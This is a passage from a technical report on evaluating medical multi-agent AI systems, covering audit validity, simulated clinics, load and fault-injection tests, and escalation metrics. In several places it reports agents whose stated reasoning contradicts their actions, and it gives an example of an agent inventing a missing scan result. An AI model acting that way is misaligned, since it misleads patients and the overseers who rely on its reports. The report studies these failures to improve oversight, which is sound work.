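Comparing the systems gives little evidence that these process failures lead directly to wrong answers. Of the five systems that the auditor could check for authority bias, HealthcareAgent had the lowest rate, 10.6%, and also the lowest accuracy, 70.2% by a count of the paper's results. MedAgents had the highest rate, 49.4%, and an accuracy of 73.3%. The models working alone scored 73.7%. A comparison of five systems with different designs can't settle the question.

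Unsupported observations are more worrying because later agents may rely on them, as happened with the surgical clamp. However, the audit's figure includes harmless mistakes and isn't weighted by severity, so misreading a specimen label would count the same as overlooking free air in the abdomen.

Suppression of a correct minority view has the clearest link to harm, because by definition the synthesis or decision adopts a wrong answer when a right one was available. In one case, a radiology agent recognized enlarged ventricles in a brain scan, but the synthesizing agent sided with two other agents that had judged the ventricles normal. The auditor flagged 481 cases of suppression in the four systems where it could check every case for this failure. Those systems gave 2,585 wrong answers, so suppression would account for only about 19% of them even if every flagged case ended in a wrong answer.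 Better handling of dissent would help, but in many of the other cases there was probably no correct dissent to preserve.

### How far to trust the auditor

All these rates depend on the auditor's judgement. To test it, Zhu and colleagues had physicians assess 400 audited steps, 40 for each failure mode. Three physicians assessed each step without seeing the auditor's verdict, and the majority decided whether it contained a failure. The paper reports an average sensitivity of 0.965, meaning that the auditor found 96.5% of the true failures in this sample.

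The sensitivity in actual use could be much lower, because the researchers selected the 400 steps by whether the auditor had flagged them, taking 200 flagged and 200 unflagged. The physicians confirmed 152 of the 200 flags (76%) and found 6 failures among the 200 unflagged steps (3%).

In real use, unflagged steps vastly outnumber flagged ones when the failure is rare. Suppose that the auditor flags a failure in 5.11% of 10,000 cases, and that the same two percentages hold:

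- It flags 511 cases, of which 76%, or about 388, are true failures.
- It leaves 9,489 cases unflagged, of which 3%, or about 285, are missed failures.

In that case, the auditor finds 388 of about 673 true failures, or 58%. Most of the misses don't show up in the validation sample because it contains as many flagged steps as unflagged ones.

The 58% is only an illustration, as it combines all ten failure modes and applies percentages from single steps to whole cases. The paper's results for each mode allow a closer check. The last two columns of this table are estimates from the other three:

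| Failure | Steps flagged | Flags confirmed | Failures among unflagged steps | Estimated true rate | Share of true failures found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repetition of initial views | 86.9% | 17 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 75% | 98% |
| Authority bias | 27.0% | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 18% | 100% |
| Unsupported observation | 10.4% | 13 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 16% | 43% |
| Neglected contradiction | 4.7% | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 9% | 46% |
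| Suppression of a correct minority view | 4.7% | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3% | 100% |

The auditor flagged the last two types of failure equally often, but a single missed failure in 20 unflagged steps lowers the estimated share found from 100% to 46%. Twenty steps are far too few to estimate that share. If 3% of unflagged steps contained a missed failure, a sample of 20 would still include none more than half the time. For suppression, the miss rate could be as high as about 14%, in which case the auditor would find only about a fifth of the true instances. If 600 unflagged steps were checked and 3% contained a missed failure, the true miss rate would probably be between about 2% and 5%.

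The estimates also suggest that authority bias is probably less common than the published rates indicate, and that unsupported observations may be more common. The physicians agreed with each other less about authority bias (kappa 0.48) and neglected contradictions (0.41) than about unsupported observations (0.72).

The auditor needs the correct answer to identify when a minority view was right. The published prompt for this probe includes the question, any image and the discussion, but no reference answer. Gemini 3 Flash, the model behind the auditor, scored only 66% by itself on the hardest text dataset and 69% on one of the radiology datasets. It flagged suppression most often on these two datasets. On a benchmark with known answers, a program can make this judgement without an AI by counting the cases in which a minority of agents had the right answer and the synthesis chose a wrong one.

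The auditor, Gemini 3 Flash, was also one of the audited models, so it sometimes checked its own work. On image questions, Gemini, GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.6V were about equally accurate when working alone (81% to 83%). Yet the auditor flagged unsupported observations in 3.6% of Gemini's first readings, 8.3% of GPT-5.2's and 21.9% of GLM-4.6V's. Gemini may have described the images better. But if the auditor misreads an image in the same way as the agent, it will not flag the error. An evaluator should repeat part of the audit with an unrelated model.

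AI judges may not classify failures consistently. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, compared AI judges given the same outputs and failure definitions and found that they could still disagree about the kind of failure. It also reports that failed runs often finish without any error signal, so evaluators can't rely on software errors to choose which logs a person should read.

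### Failures that a medical list can miss

The ten failure modes come from systems that discuss exam questions. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that agents with tools, access to patient records or the ability to order tests may fail in other ways. A list of failure modes from outside medicine can cover some of these.

The usual starting point is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports that they derived it from 150 logs with the help of expert annotators, whose kappa was 0.88. The full collection has 1,642 logs from seven agent frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), and a language model labelled them. MAST's 14 failure modes fall into three categories, all of which could affect the man with abdominal pain:

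- System design: the information-gathering agent's instructions never tell it to record drugs that a patient has stopped.
- Misalignment between agents: its notes mention the blood thinner, but the diagnosing agent ignores them.
- Verification: the system sends him home without checking the diagnosis against his record.

MedAgentAudit covers the second category best. The third, verification, is especially important when no doctor reviews the case, because the system's own check is then the last one. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies MAST to AI agents that conduct investigations, found that verification failures strongly predicted task failure. It reports incorrect verification at 9.1% and withheld information at only 0.8%. The figure for withheld information may be too low, because logs don't necessarily show what an agent knew but didn't send.

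General categories don't always fit new failures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined three failures of agents that estimated probabilities. Two matched MAST categories. In one of these, a correct minority view disappeared after other agents criticized it, and in the other, later agents gave a confident estimate without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence. The third failure, in which the agents settled on a midpoint between their estimates, did not fit any single category well. An auditor limited to a fixed list would either put such a case in the wrong category or miss it, so physicians should also read some logs without a list.

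Cemri and colleagues argued that better models "will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy", as quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), an early version of their study found that clearer roles and better orchestration weren't enough either. MedAgentAudit's results partly support the claim about models. Repetition occurred in more than 94% of cases with every model, but authority bias on text questions was about ten times as common with Qwen-3 as with GPT-5.2, which suggests that a better model can substantially reduce some failures.

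### From the log to the cause

MedAgentAudit gives every agent the whole case, so it can't measure how a fact gets lost when only one agent has it. In the emergency department, only the information-gathering agent hears from the patient. An evaluator can test this handoff by planting a fact in simulated cases and following it through the log:

| Step | Cases with the stopped blood thinner stated correctly |
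| --- | --- |
| The patient mentions it | 100 |
| The information-gathering agent's notes | 97 |
| The orchestrator's summary | 81 |
| The diagnosing agent's explanation | 79 |

In this invented example, 16 of the 21 losses happen when the orchestrator writes its summary, so that is the step to fix first. As with TBFact, the evaluator should count distortions separately from omissions.

Tracing an error is harder when the evaluator doesn't know in advance what went wrong. An auditor that first notices an error two steps after it began will blame the wrong agent. *DCFA* (2026) proposes a method for attributing failures to their causes, but still describes why and how these systems go off course as a critical research gap.

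The logged reasoning may not be what produced the decision. Seck tested AI systems on 11 appeals against insurers' refusals to pay for treatment. In one case where the refusal was justified, two single-agent systems correctly recognized that the patient didn't meet the criteria but overturned the refusal anyway. One had written a long, structured plan with the correct analysis, then contradicted it in its decision.

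This is thin evidence, from one independent researcher who was comparing the two systems with his own. The totals are also unreliable. Seck reports 10 correct decisions for his system and 6 and 5 for the other two, but the case-by-case results add up to 9, 5 and 4. Still, the pattern resembles what happened in PhysicianBench when agents described the right order in a note but never placed it. An audit of the reasoning alone would miss both failures. At A3, the system acts without approval for the individual case and its decision reaches the patient, so at least one probe should compare the final analysis with the action the system takes.

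MedAgentAudit contains similar hints that agents' explanations don't always reflect how they reached their answers. When asked whether major cancer surgery is riskier in July, the synthesizing agent gave one answer in the first round and another in the second, but cited the same findings for both, so those findings can't explain the change. The three specialists who gave incompatible reasons for the same staging answer may also have reached it through something their explanations don't mention, such as a shared tendency of the underlying model.

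Seck proposes recording each step of the reasoning as it happens, in a ledger that reveals any later alteration. This would help an investigator after an accident, but it doesn't establish that the recorded reasons caused the decision.

Changing a message and rerunning the rest of the case is a better test of causes. The evaluator would take a run in which the diagnosing agent ordered the man's CT angiogram and gave the stopped blood thinner as the reason. She would delete that fact from the handoff, keep everything else the same, and rerun the agent 20 times. She would also run it 20 times with the original message, because its answers vary from run to run. If it orders the scan in 18 of 20 runs with the fact and 7 of 20 without it, the fact clearly influenced the decision. If it orders the scan in 18 runs either way, the stated reason is probably not the real one, or the raised lactate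 was enough by itself. Removing the lactate as well would help separate these two possibilities.

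## Testing the whole workflow in simulation

Rerunning the diagnosing agent with an altered message shows whether it would still order the man's CT angiogram. Whether he gets the scan in time also depends on the queue for the scanner, the other patients and what the agents do while they wait. An evaluator can test all of this together in a simulated clinic without putting a patient at risk.

### The parts of a simulated clinic

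A complete simulated clinic has five parts:

- The patient agent is a language model that plays a patient. It answers the clinical agents' questions from a written history.
- The sandboxed health record works like a hospital's record system but has no connection to a real one, so an order placed in it affects nobody.
- The tools are the actions open to the clinical agents, such as ordering a blood test or prescribing a drug.
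- The clock makes each action take time, and patients can get worse while they wait.
- The scorer compares what happened with what should have happened. It can be a program, a physician or another language model.

For the 68-year-old man, the evaluator would write a history that includes the stopped blood thinner and instruct the patient agent to mention it only if asked. The three clinical agents and their orchestrator then work on the case as they would in a hospital. If the information-gathering agent never asks about medicines, the diagnosing agent may order only a lactate test. The result arrives after 30 minutes on the simulated clock, the man gets worse at minute 50, and the scorer records that the scan came too late.

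Many simulators lack some of these parts. AgentClinic, for example, has no clock and simulates one patient at a time. Even so, models can do far worse on its simulated cases than on written questions, so a high exam score is not a good reason to skip simulation.

### What to score

A full run allows measures that no test of a single agent can provide:

| Measure | What to count | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
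| Correct and timely treatment | Patients who get every essential action before a deadline | The man has his scan and a surgeon sees him within the hour |
| Harmful acts | Orders that would injure the patient | Two agents each prescribe a full dose of blood thinner |
| Harmful omissions | Essential actions that never happen | The system sends him home without a scan |
| Completed pathways | Cases that reach a proper end point | The system admits him instead of waiting forever for a message |
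| Tests and cost | Tests per patient and their price | He has three scans when one would do |
| Differences between groups | The gap between groups on any other measure | Patients who speak only French wait longer |

Simulations can also score escalation, the system's decision to stop and pass a case to a human.

### MIRA and the physicians

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed sandbox for MIRA, a physician agent that runs on GPT-4o. MIRA chats with a patient agent and has 11 tools with more than 85,000 options for tests, drugs and procedures. Its orders go to a server that uses FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records. MIRA is a single agent, but a team of agents could work in the same environment.

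The 574 cases came from the records of real patients at one Boston hospital, who each had one of eight conditions. MIRA's diagnosis was right in 88.9% of them, with accuracy ranging from 72.4% for pneumonia to 98.6% for appendicitis. On 311 cases, the researchers compared MIRA with two groups of physicians in Germany who questioned the same patient agent. MIRA scored 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a mixed group of four residents and two board-certified physicians.

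The comparison probably favours MIRA. The sandbox had no panels of blood tests, so physicians had to tick each test separately in a list of 246. MIRA requested 51.1% of the blood tests that the patients had actually received, while the board-certified physicians requested 28.3%. The physicians may have requested fewer partly because the process was tedious. The comparison also lacked specialists in emergency medicine, because Germany has no separate specialty for it. On the other hand, MIRA's base model is already outdated, as The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* points out, and a newer model might do better.

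MIRA still got about 38 of the 311 diagnoses wrong, or one in eight. Its treatment scores exclude those patients, because Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues scored procedures and adherence to guidelines only in cases that both MIRA and the physicians had diagnosed correctly. This is a fair way to compare skill in treatment, but patients with the wrong diagnosis are the most likely to get the wrong treatment. If a system diagnoses 88 of 100 patients correctly and treats 90% of those properly, only about 79 get both a correct diagnosis and proper treatment, so its system-level score should be about 79%.

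The safety results are encouraging but rest on few patients. One board-certified physician, who didn't know which plans came from MIRA, checked its prescribing for 56 patients. The physician found no severe drug interactions, allergy conflicts, unsafe opioid prescriptions, doses unsuited to the patient's kidney function or dangerous combinations of drugs that affect heart rhythm. With so few patients, the true rate of any one of these problems could still be about 5%. Three patients had duplicate orders, which the physician considered clinically reasonable. The physician could also mark a plan "likely safe" when the record held no information to the contrary, which is weaker than evidence of safety.

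Smaller prescribing errors did occur. Of the 468 prescriptions for the 56 patients, 15 had the wrong route (for example, by mouth instead of into a vein) and 11 had the wrong dose. The wrong doses made up 2.4% of prescriptions, but if each was for a different patient, they would have affected 20% of patients.

Every patient in the main benchmark had been admitted, so it couldn't test the most dangerous decision for the man with abdominal pain, which is to send him home. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues therefore constructed 80 further cases of pneumonia or a clot in the lung. A modified version of MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed a bed and 9 of the 42 who didn't. Unnecessary admissions are the safer error, although they might be a problem in a full department. With only 38 patients who needed admission, a true miss rate of about 8% could have gone unnoticed.

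They also tested whether MIRA did equally well with different patients. In 80 cases, they changed one trait at a time: the patient's sex, anxiety, a conviction of being healthy or of having cancer, or speaking only German or French. Anxiety lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, and changing the patient's sex lowered it by 10.0 (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 17.5). The drop after changing sex was not significant after correction for the six comparisons. The paper describes MIRA's performance as stable, but 80 cases couldn't rule out a large difference. A hospital would need a bigger test before letting such a system act alone.

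### Whole pathways in CP-Env

A patient often passes through several departments, and each one adds a handoff. *CP-Env* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a hospital with four stages: triage, specialist consultation, testing, and final diagnosis and treatment. Patients can go back for more tests, and the specialist can convene a meeting with other disciplines. The model under test plays all the physicians. After each encounter it has to write a report, which the next physician agent reads. This lets an evaluator follow a fact, such as the stopped blood thinner, from one department to the next.

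CP-Env has 13 measures, ranging from the choice of department to privacy and empathy. Four of them show how differently models can perform on parts of the same workflow:

| Model | Pathways completed | Right diagnosis in top five | Overlap with the tests in the real case | Ordered results used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 93.3% | 47.4% | 3.1% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9% | 40.7% | 5.3% | 12.4% |
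| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7% | 41.0% | 25.4% | 93.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74.9% | 41.4% | 24.2% | 93.2% |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 80.1% | 17.9% | 24.3% | 47.0% |

A model can complete a pathway without providing good care. If the first two columns cover the same cases, GPT-5 reached the end of at least 46% of them without the right diagnosis among its first five. Llama 4 Scout diagnosed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro but failed to finish a quarter of its pathways. Zhu, Huang and colleagues attribute many such failures to hallucinations in long workflows, which trapped models in loops of reasoning. With no clinician involved, a loop like this would leave the patient waiting for care.

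The third column shows the number of tests ordered by both the real doctors and the model, divided by the number ordered by either. If the doctors ordered 5 tests and the model orders the same 5 plus 45 others, the overlap is 5 out of 50, or 10%. GPT-5's very low score therefore suggests heavy over-testing, which a diagnosis score would not show. The score may also be low because the scorer failed to match different names for the same test.

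The diagnostic figures don't carry over to an ordinary emergency department. The cases come from leading medical journals, which tend to publish unusual patients, and all of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

### A shift with twelve patients

CP-Env and MIRA's sandbox handle each patient separately, but in an emergency department, time spent on one patient makes others wait. In *Asclepius*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Luo and colleagues' Clinical Environment Simulator (CES), which includes this effect.

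One turn in CES lasts five simulated minutes, and a shift lasts six hours. Twelve patients arrive at different times in a department with four beds, six nurses, one CT scanner and one physician, played by the agent under test. Severely ill patients start to deteriorate if the agent hasn't completed the essential actions within a hidden time limit of 30 to 60 minutes. Blood tests take at least 15 minutes, and an emergency "code blue" occupies the physician for 20 to 30 minutes.

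An AI judge rates each patient's care from 1 to 5 on diagnosis, critical actions, timeliness and disposition (whether the patient goes home, to a ward or elsewhere). A single agent built on Claude Opus 4.6, with clinical tools and a handwritten manual, scored 4.39 for diagnosis but 2.94 for critical actions and 3.34 for timeliness. Among the patients it diagnosed correctly, 19% got no treatment specific to their disease.

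In one of these incomplete treatments, the patient had atrial flutter, a fast and abnormal heart rhythm. The agent made the right diagnosis, which would have earned full marks on a diagnostic benchmark. It ordered a blood thinner and fluids, but nothing to slow the heart. The patient's heart rate rose from 135 to 153 beats per minute, and the oxygen level fell from 95% to 86%.

The agent also got worse as the shift went on. It discharged, admitted or transferred 16% of patients after at most one treatment order in the first two hours, and 57% in the last two. Some patients need little treatment, so not all of these decisions were wrong. But a change in the patients' needs can't explain the rise, because the rate for Asclepius, an improved system that Yuan and colleagues tested on the same patients, rose only from 10% to 12%.

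Asclepius gives the single agent a library of treatment guidance, a manual that another AI rewrites between shifts, and three subagents to choose the next patient, form the diagnosis and check the treatment. It scored 3.67 for critical actions and 3.79 for timeliness, with almost no change in diagnosis. Yuan and colleagues had used six of the ten shifts to improve the manual. On the other four, the gain in critical actions was still significant (0.63 points, P = 0.024), but the gains in timeliness and overall score were not. Adding only the subagents raised the overall score on those four shifts from 3.78 to 3.97, the same as full Asclepius, but this could be due to chance because each shift was run only once.

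The subagents scored higher on critical actions when they placed orders themselves (3.67) than when they sent recommendations to the main agent (3.41). In that handoff, the main agent rephrased the recommendations, and the software sometimes failed to match the new wording to an available order. Removing the handoff helped, but it gave more agents the authority to place orders, and each would need its own permission tests.

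Asclepius's improvement in timeliness for severe patients looks larger than it is. The single agent scored 1.13 points lower on timeliness for these patients than for the rest, and Asclepius cut the gap to 0.23. A system that neglects its sickest patients would be a serious danger without review. But the "severe" patients were the 20 whose care the judge had rated worst in the single agent's own run, and a group chosen for its bad results will usually do better the next time, whichever system treats it. It would be fairer to compare patients by the severity class that CES assigns them before the shift starts.

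### Load as a separate test

CES combines several difficulties, including waiting times, scarce beds and patients who deteriorate. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) varied just one, the number of tasks that arrive together. They gave AI systems batches of 5 to 80 tasks, which involved finding information, extracting data and calculating doses. Either a single agent handled the whole batch, or an orchestrator assigned each task to a separate worker agent.

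| | 5 tasks | 80 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team: accuracy | 90.6% | 65.3% |
| Team: expected wrong answers | 0.5 | 28 |
| Single agent: accuracy | 73.1% | 16.6% |
| Single agent: expected wrong answers | 1.3 | 67 |

The team also used up to 65 times fewer tokens. Mount Sinai's press release, *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care*, describes the team's performance as "steady". That overstates its stability, since the share of wrong answers rose from 9.4% to 34.7%.

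Once nobody reviews the output, the 65.3% matters more than the team's lead over the single agent. A clinician who catches 60% of errors would let about 11 of the 28 wrong answers through. Without her, all 28 take effect, and the affected patients are no better off because another design would have made 67 mistakes. Some wrong answers are harmless and others could be tenfold overdoses, so the hospital also needs to know how serious the errors are.

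Load also affects review. A clinician checking 80 outputs will probably catch a smaller share of errors than one checking five, so the catch rate falls as the error rate rises. A hospital may be most tempted to drop review on its busiest nights, when the system makes the most mistakes.

The single agent in this experiment is a weak baseline. Software could call the same agent 80 times with one task each, without any coordination between agents, and working on one task at a time might account for much of the team's advantage. The team's decline is harder to explain. If each worker has only one task, its work shouldn't get harder as the batch grows, so the orchestrator may be assigning tasks wrongly or losing answers. To test this, an evaluator could send the 80 tasks straight to the workers. If they get about 90% right, the orchestrator is at fault. According to Mount Sinai, the orchestrator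 logs every step, so its logs should help locate the errors.

A hospital could test its own system by raising the number of simultaneous patients step by step until a measure crosses a preset limit. If the limit were 5% wrong answers, this team would fail with the smallest batch. If a system passes at 20 patients but not at 40, the hospital might let it act alone only with up to 20.

### Injecting faults

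The simulations described so far mostly work as intended. Real hospitals have wrong entries, lost reports and frozen software, and clinicians often work around them without recording it. In fault injection, the evaluator introduces one such problem on purpose and watches what the system does. Four faults would test different weaknesses in the case of the man with abdominal pain:

| Fault | Detection | Spread | Recovery |
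| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The record falsely lists a severe allergy to contrast dye | An agent notices that he had a contrast scan last year without trouble | Other agents repeat the allergy, and one cancels the CT angiogram | The system checks with him and restores the order |
| The scan takes place, but the report never arrives | The diagnosing agent states that it has no result | It invents a normal result, and another agent prepares his discharge | The system requests the report again |
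| The interpreting agent stalls before it passes on the lactate | The orchestrator notices the missing reply within a set time | Other agents carry on as if the lactate were normal | The orchestrator restarts the agent or calls a doctor |
| Two agents edit one drug order, one because of his kidneys and one because of his weight | The software flags the conflicting edits | The later edit overwrites the earlier one, and his notes show a dose he isn't getting | One agent recalculates the dose from both facts |

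Detection is the share of faulty runs in which the system recognizes the problem, and the time it takes to do so. Spread is the number of later messages and orders that rely on the false or missing information. Recovery is the share of faulty runs in which the patient still gets the right care in time. An agent that mentions the contradictory allergy in its notes but cancels the scan anyway has detected the fault without recovering from it.

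The evaluator also needs runs without the fault, because the system sometimes fails anyway. Suppose the man gets his scan in time in 92 of 100 normal runs but in only 69 of 100 runs with the false allergy. The fault then reduces timely scans by 23 per 100 runs. Suppose also that the system notices the contradiction in 55 of the faulty runs and gets him the scan in time in 49 of those. It usually recovers once it notices, so the developer should work on detection first.

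How often a fault occurs matters too. If one in 200 patients who need this scan has a false allergy entry, the 23 points amount to about 12 delayed or missed scans per 10,000 patients. An agent might stall every day but do less damage each time. These numbers are all invented, and a hospital would take the frequencies from its own incident reports and software logs.

To make the results more reliable, the evaluator should check the record itself for each order, as in tests of a single agent. She should also repeat the faults with more patients, because an orchestrator that detects a missing lactate among five patients may fail to detect it among forty.

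### Objections to simulated clinics

Simulated patients tend to be easier to question than real ones. In the *Peer Review File* (2026) for the MIRA paper, a referee objected that its patient agent acts as a "perfect historian", because its history comes from discharge summaries that doctors wrote after the event. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues responded by testing the patient agent. It answered consistently in 99.4% of 622 pairs of original and rephrased questions. It never revealed the diagnosis early in 933 conversations or 880 attempts to trick it. They also argued that neither MIRA nor the physicians had an advantage, because both faced the same patient agent.

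These tests show that the patient agent follows its script, but not that the script matches how a frightened man in severe pain would behave. The argument about equal conditions supports the comparison with physicians, but not the 87.8% itself, which might well be lower with real patients. An evaluator can test this by making the patient agent forget the name of the patient's blood thinner, contradict itself or answer a different question from the one asked. The referee eventually accepted that only a study with real patients could remove the limitation.

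Another problem is that a record contains only the tests that somebody did. In the first version of MIRA's sandbox, according to a referee, any other request returned "N/A". If the man's real doctors never ordered a CT angiogram, an agent that rightly asks for one gets no benefit from it. When a result does come back, it also gives the agent a clue about what those doctors suspected. CES avoids both problems by generating results with a language model, but the model can make clinical mistakes. CES automatically checks for implausible output, and a physician agreed with those checks on 92.5% of 2,802 items. The referee proposed having a clinician act as the record system and supply realistic results and delays. That would be slow but worth doing for a few dozen high-risk cases.

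The choice of records can make a benchmark easier still. MIRA includes only patients whose emergency department diagnosis matched their discharge diagnosis. The researchers reasonably wanted cases that could be solved with the first day's information. But the rule also excludes patients whom the original doctors first misdiagnosed, such as someone admitted with a supposed stomach bug who turns out to have a blocked artery.

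AI judges attract the most suspicion, partly because MIRA and its judges came from the same model family. To check for bias, a physician reviewed 200 of the judge's decisions about diagnoses and agreed with 96.5%. Even if the judge had wrongly passed 3.5% of MIRA's answers and wrongly failed 3.5% of the physicians', those errors would explain only 7 of the almost 10 percentage points between MIRA and the board-certified group, so MIRA probably did perform better. But a 3.5% error rate is too high for measuring a harm that affects 1% of patients, so physicians should review every suspected harm and a large sample of the other cases.

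In CES, GPT-4.1 both generates the patients' physiology and serves as the main judge. Yuan and colleagues had four other models grade the same runs, and all four sets of scores showed similar gains for Asclepius. The gains are therefore unlikely to result from errors peculiar to one judge, but all five models could still make the same mistakes. In earlier work on CES, a human rater's scores for 48 encounters agreed closely with the judge's (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but no expert has checked the judge's scores for Asclepius.

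A scoring rule can be unfair even when the judge applies it perfectly. In the first version of the MIRA study, the agent matched 94.6% of patients' existing medicines, while the physicians matched 5.1%. The physicians had often written "Continue home meds", which is normal practice, but the rule counted this as no match. After the researchers changed the rule, the board-certified physicians differed from the record in only 11.5% of decisions. Some of their choices in those cases may have been as good as the recorded ones, so a scorer should accept more than one correct treatment.

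Finally, the model's training data may have included the test cases. MIRA's records come from MIMIC-IV, a database that researchers can use after registration. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues think it unlikely that GPT-4o was trained on it, but they can't exclude this and suggest treating their results as a possible upper limit. Developers can also tune a system to its test cases even if the model wasn't trained on them. Asclepius's overall gain was 0.36 points on the six shifts used to improve its manual and 0.19 on the four shifts that weren't used for this.

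The best remedy is to use cases that neither the model nor the developer can have seen, such as a hospital's own patients from the past month. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* adapts MIRA's pairing of a physician agent and a patient agent to run entirely on local computers, so the records can stay in the hospital. Shadow mode goes further by using current patients whose final diagnosis nobody yet knows.

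## Measuring escalation to humans and supervision by other AI

A hospital that withdraws case-specific review needs a replacement for it. This could be escalation to a human or a supervisory agent, a separate AI system that checks the clinical agents' work and can block it or raise an alarm. Either way, clinicians see only some of the cases, so an evaluator must check whether those are the cases that need their attention and whether they have time to deal with them.

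### Missed and unnecessary escalation

An escalation is missed when the system handles alone a case that needed a human, and unnecessary when the system passes to a human a case it could safely have handled. To count both errors, the evaluator needs a reference decision on whether each case needed a human, preferably from clinicians who don't know what the system did. The escalation rate alone doesn't show whether the system escalates the right cases, because a system that escalates 10% of its cases could be selecting them at random.

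A system that escalates more readily misses fewer cases but wastes more of the doctor's time. A cost-weighted score combines the two errors:

Cost = w × missed escalations + unnecessary escalations

Here w is the number of unnecessary escalations that would be as bad as one missed escalation. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients need a doctor, and that the system escalates everyone whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. All the numbers are invented:

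| Threshold | Escalated | Missed | Unnecessary | Cost if w = 20 | Cost if w = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 50 | 20 | 20 | 420 | 2,020 |
| 5% | 122 | 8 | 80 | 240 | 880 |
| 1% | 399 | 1 | 350 | 370 | 450 |

The 5% threshold is best if w is 20, and the 1% threshold is best if w is 100. The two break even when w is about 39. The hospital should therefore agree on w before it sees any results. For the 68-year-old man with abdominal pain, a missed escalation could be fatal and an unnecessary one would take a few minutes, so a high w makes sense. A question about an appointment would justify a much lower w.

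### Testing escalation in a changing case

Many cases don't need a doctor at first and then do. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents*, propose testing agents on short simulated episodes in which something changes partway through. Each episode has five fields, which for this man could be:

1. Initial context: his record lists atrial fibrillation and a blood thinner, and he reports three hours of severe pain.
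2. State-changing event: he mentions that he stopped the blood thinner two weeks ago.
3. Allowed actions: the system may ask a question, search the record, revise its notes, decline to answer or escalate.
4. Reference decision: it should correct the entry about the blood thinner and escalate at once.
5. Scoring rubric: the evaluator lists the facts that the system must keep, revise or drop, and the details that the doctor must receive.

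Two qualified annotators write the reference decision independently, and a third settles disagreements. Yao and colleagues provide four templates, each with its own main score:

| Template | What changes | Main score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation update | A late detail from the chart affects a draft note | Whether the agent corrects the note and leaves the rest alone |
| Evidence retrieval | A new constraint applies to the question | Whether suitable sources support the decision |
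| Patient messaging | A message contains a sign of danger | Escalation utility |
| Triage handoff | An interruption breaks into a long case | Share of required details that are present and correct |

Escalation utility is a fuller version of the cost score:

U = u_TP·TP + u_TN·TN − c_FN·FN − c_FP·FP

TP is the number of necessary escalations the system made, TN the number of cases it correctly did not escalate, FN the number of necessary escalations it missed, and FP the number of unnecessary escalations it made. Each has its own weight, which the evaluator declares in advance and a clinical governance group reviews. If a patient reports worsening breathlessness after a change of medicine, a brief acknowledgement and an escalation can score higher than a long, correct explanation.

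The score depends on the share of test patients who need a doctor, so it could mislead a hospital with a different share. If half of the 1,000 test patients needed a doctor instead of 5%, and the system's accuracy in each group stayed the same, the score at w = 20 (lower is better) would be about 384 for the 1% threshold and 1,642 for the 5% threshold, reversing the ranking in the table. An evaluator who fills a test with emergencies has to reweight the results to match the hospital's actual patients.

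Yao and colleagues also want separate evidence for the model, the agent and the simulated workflow. A model might correctly identify mesenteric ischaemia as an emergency, and an agent built on it might find the raised lactate, but the workflow could still send the doctor an incomplete handoff. Under their reporting rule, nobody may cite a good result at one level as evidence for a stronger claim. Even good workflow results support claims only about the tested episodes, not about patient safety or time saved.

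The protocol is a sensible design, but it includes no dataset or results, so it is unknown how well annotators would agree on when to escalate.

### Whether a human can respond

A correct escalation helps the patient only if somebody acts on it in time. The evaluator should measure how long a clinician takes to act after the system decides to escalate, and record what the system does in the meantime. It might hold his discharge and repeat his blood test, or proceed without waiting for a response.

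The 1% threshold misses only one patient, the fewest in the first table, but it can leave more patients without help than the 5% threshold when doctors' time is limited. Suppose that the 1,000 patients arrive over one day at a group of hospitals, where one doctor at a time is on duty around the clock to take escalations, and each escalation takes ten minutes. The 1% threshold produces 399 escalations, which would take 66.5 hours, but the doctors can handle only 144 in 24 hours. If they take escalations in no particular order, they reach about 18 of the 49 escalated patients who need a doctor. That leaves 32 patients without help that day, including the one the system missed, compared with 8 at the 5% threshold.

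Sorting the queue by risk would largely solve this, because she would see every patient above 5% risk first. She would then have time for 22 more patients, and the other 255 escalations would go unanswered.

Even the 5% threshold keeps her busy for 85% of the day. If patients arrive at random and handling times vary widely (an exponential distribution), the average wait is

s × b / (1 − b)

where s is the average handling time and b the share of the time that she is busy. That gives about 55 minutes, and roughly a third of patients wait more than an hour. Real arrivals bunch up in the evening, which makes the wait longer. For a man who needs a scan within the hour, the average matters less than the share of escalations answered before a deadline, so an evaluator should report that share for the busiest hours.

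The handoff also has to give the doctor enough to act on. Yao and colleagues score its completeness as the share of required details that are present and correct. A handoff with seven of eight details scores 88%, even if the missing detail is that the blood thinner was stopped, so the evaluator should report critical omissions separately. A more direct test is to give the handoff to a doctor who doesn't know the case and ask what she would do next. If she has to search the record for ten minutes before ordering the CT angiogram, the handoff didn't give her enough to act on.

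### ADVOCATE and its targets

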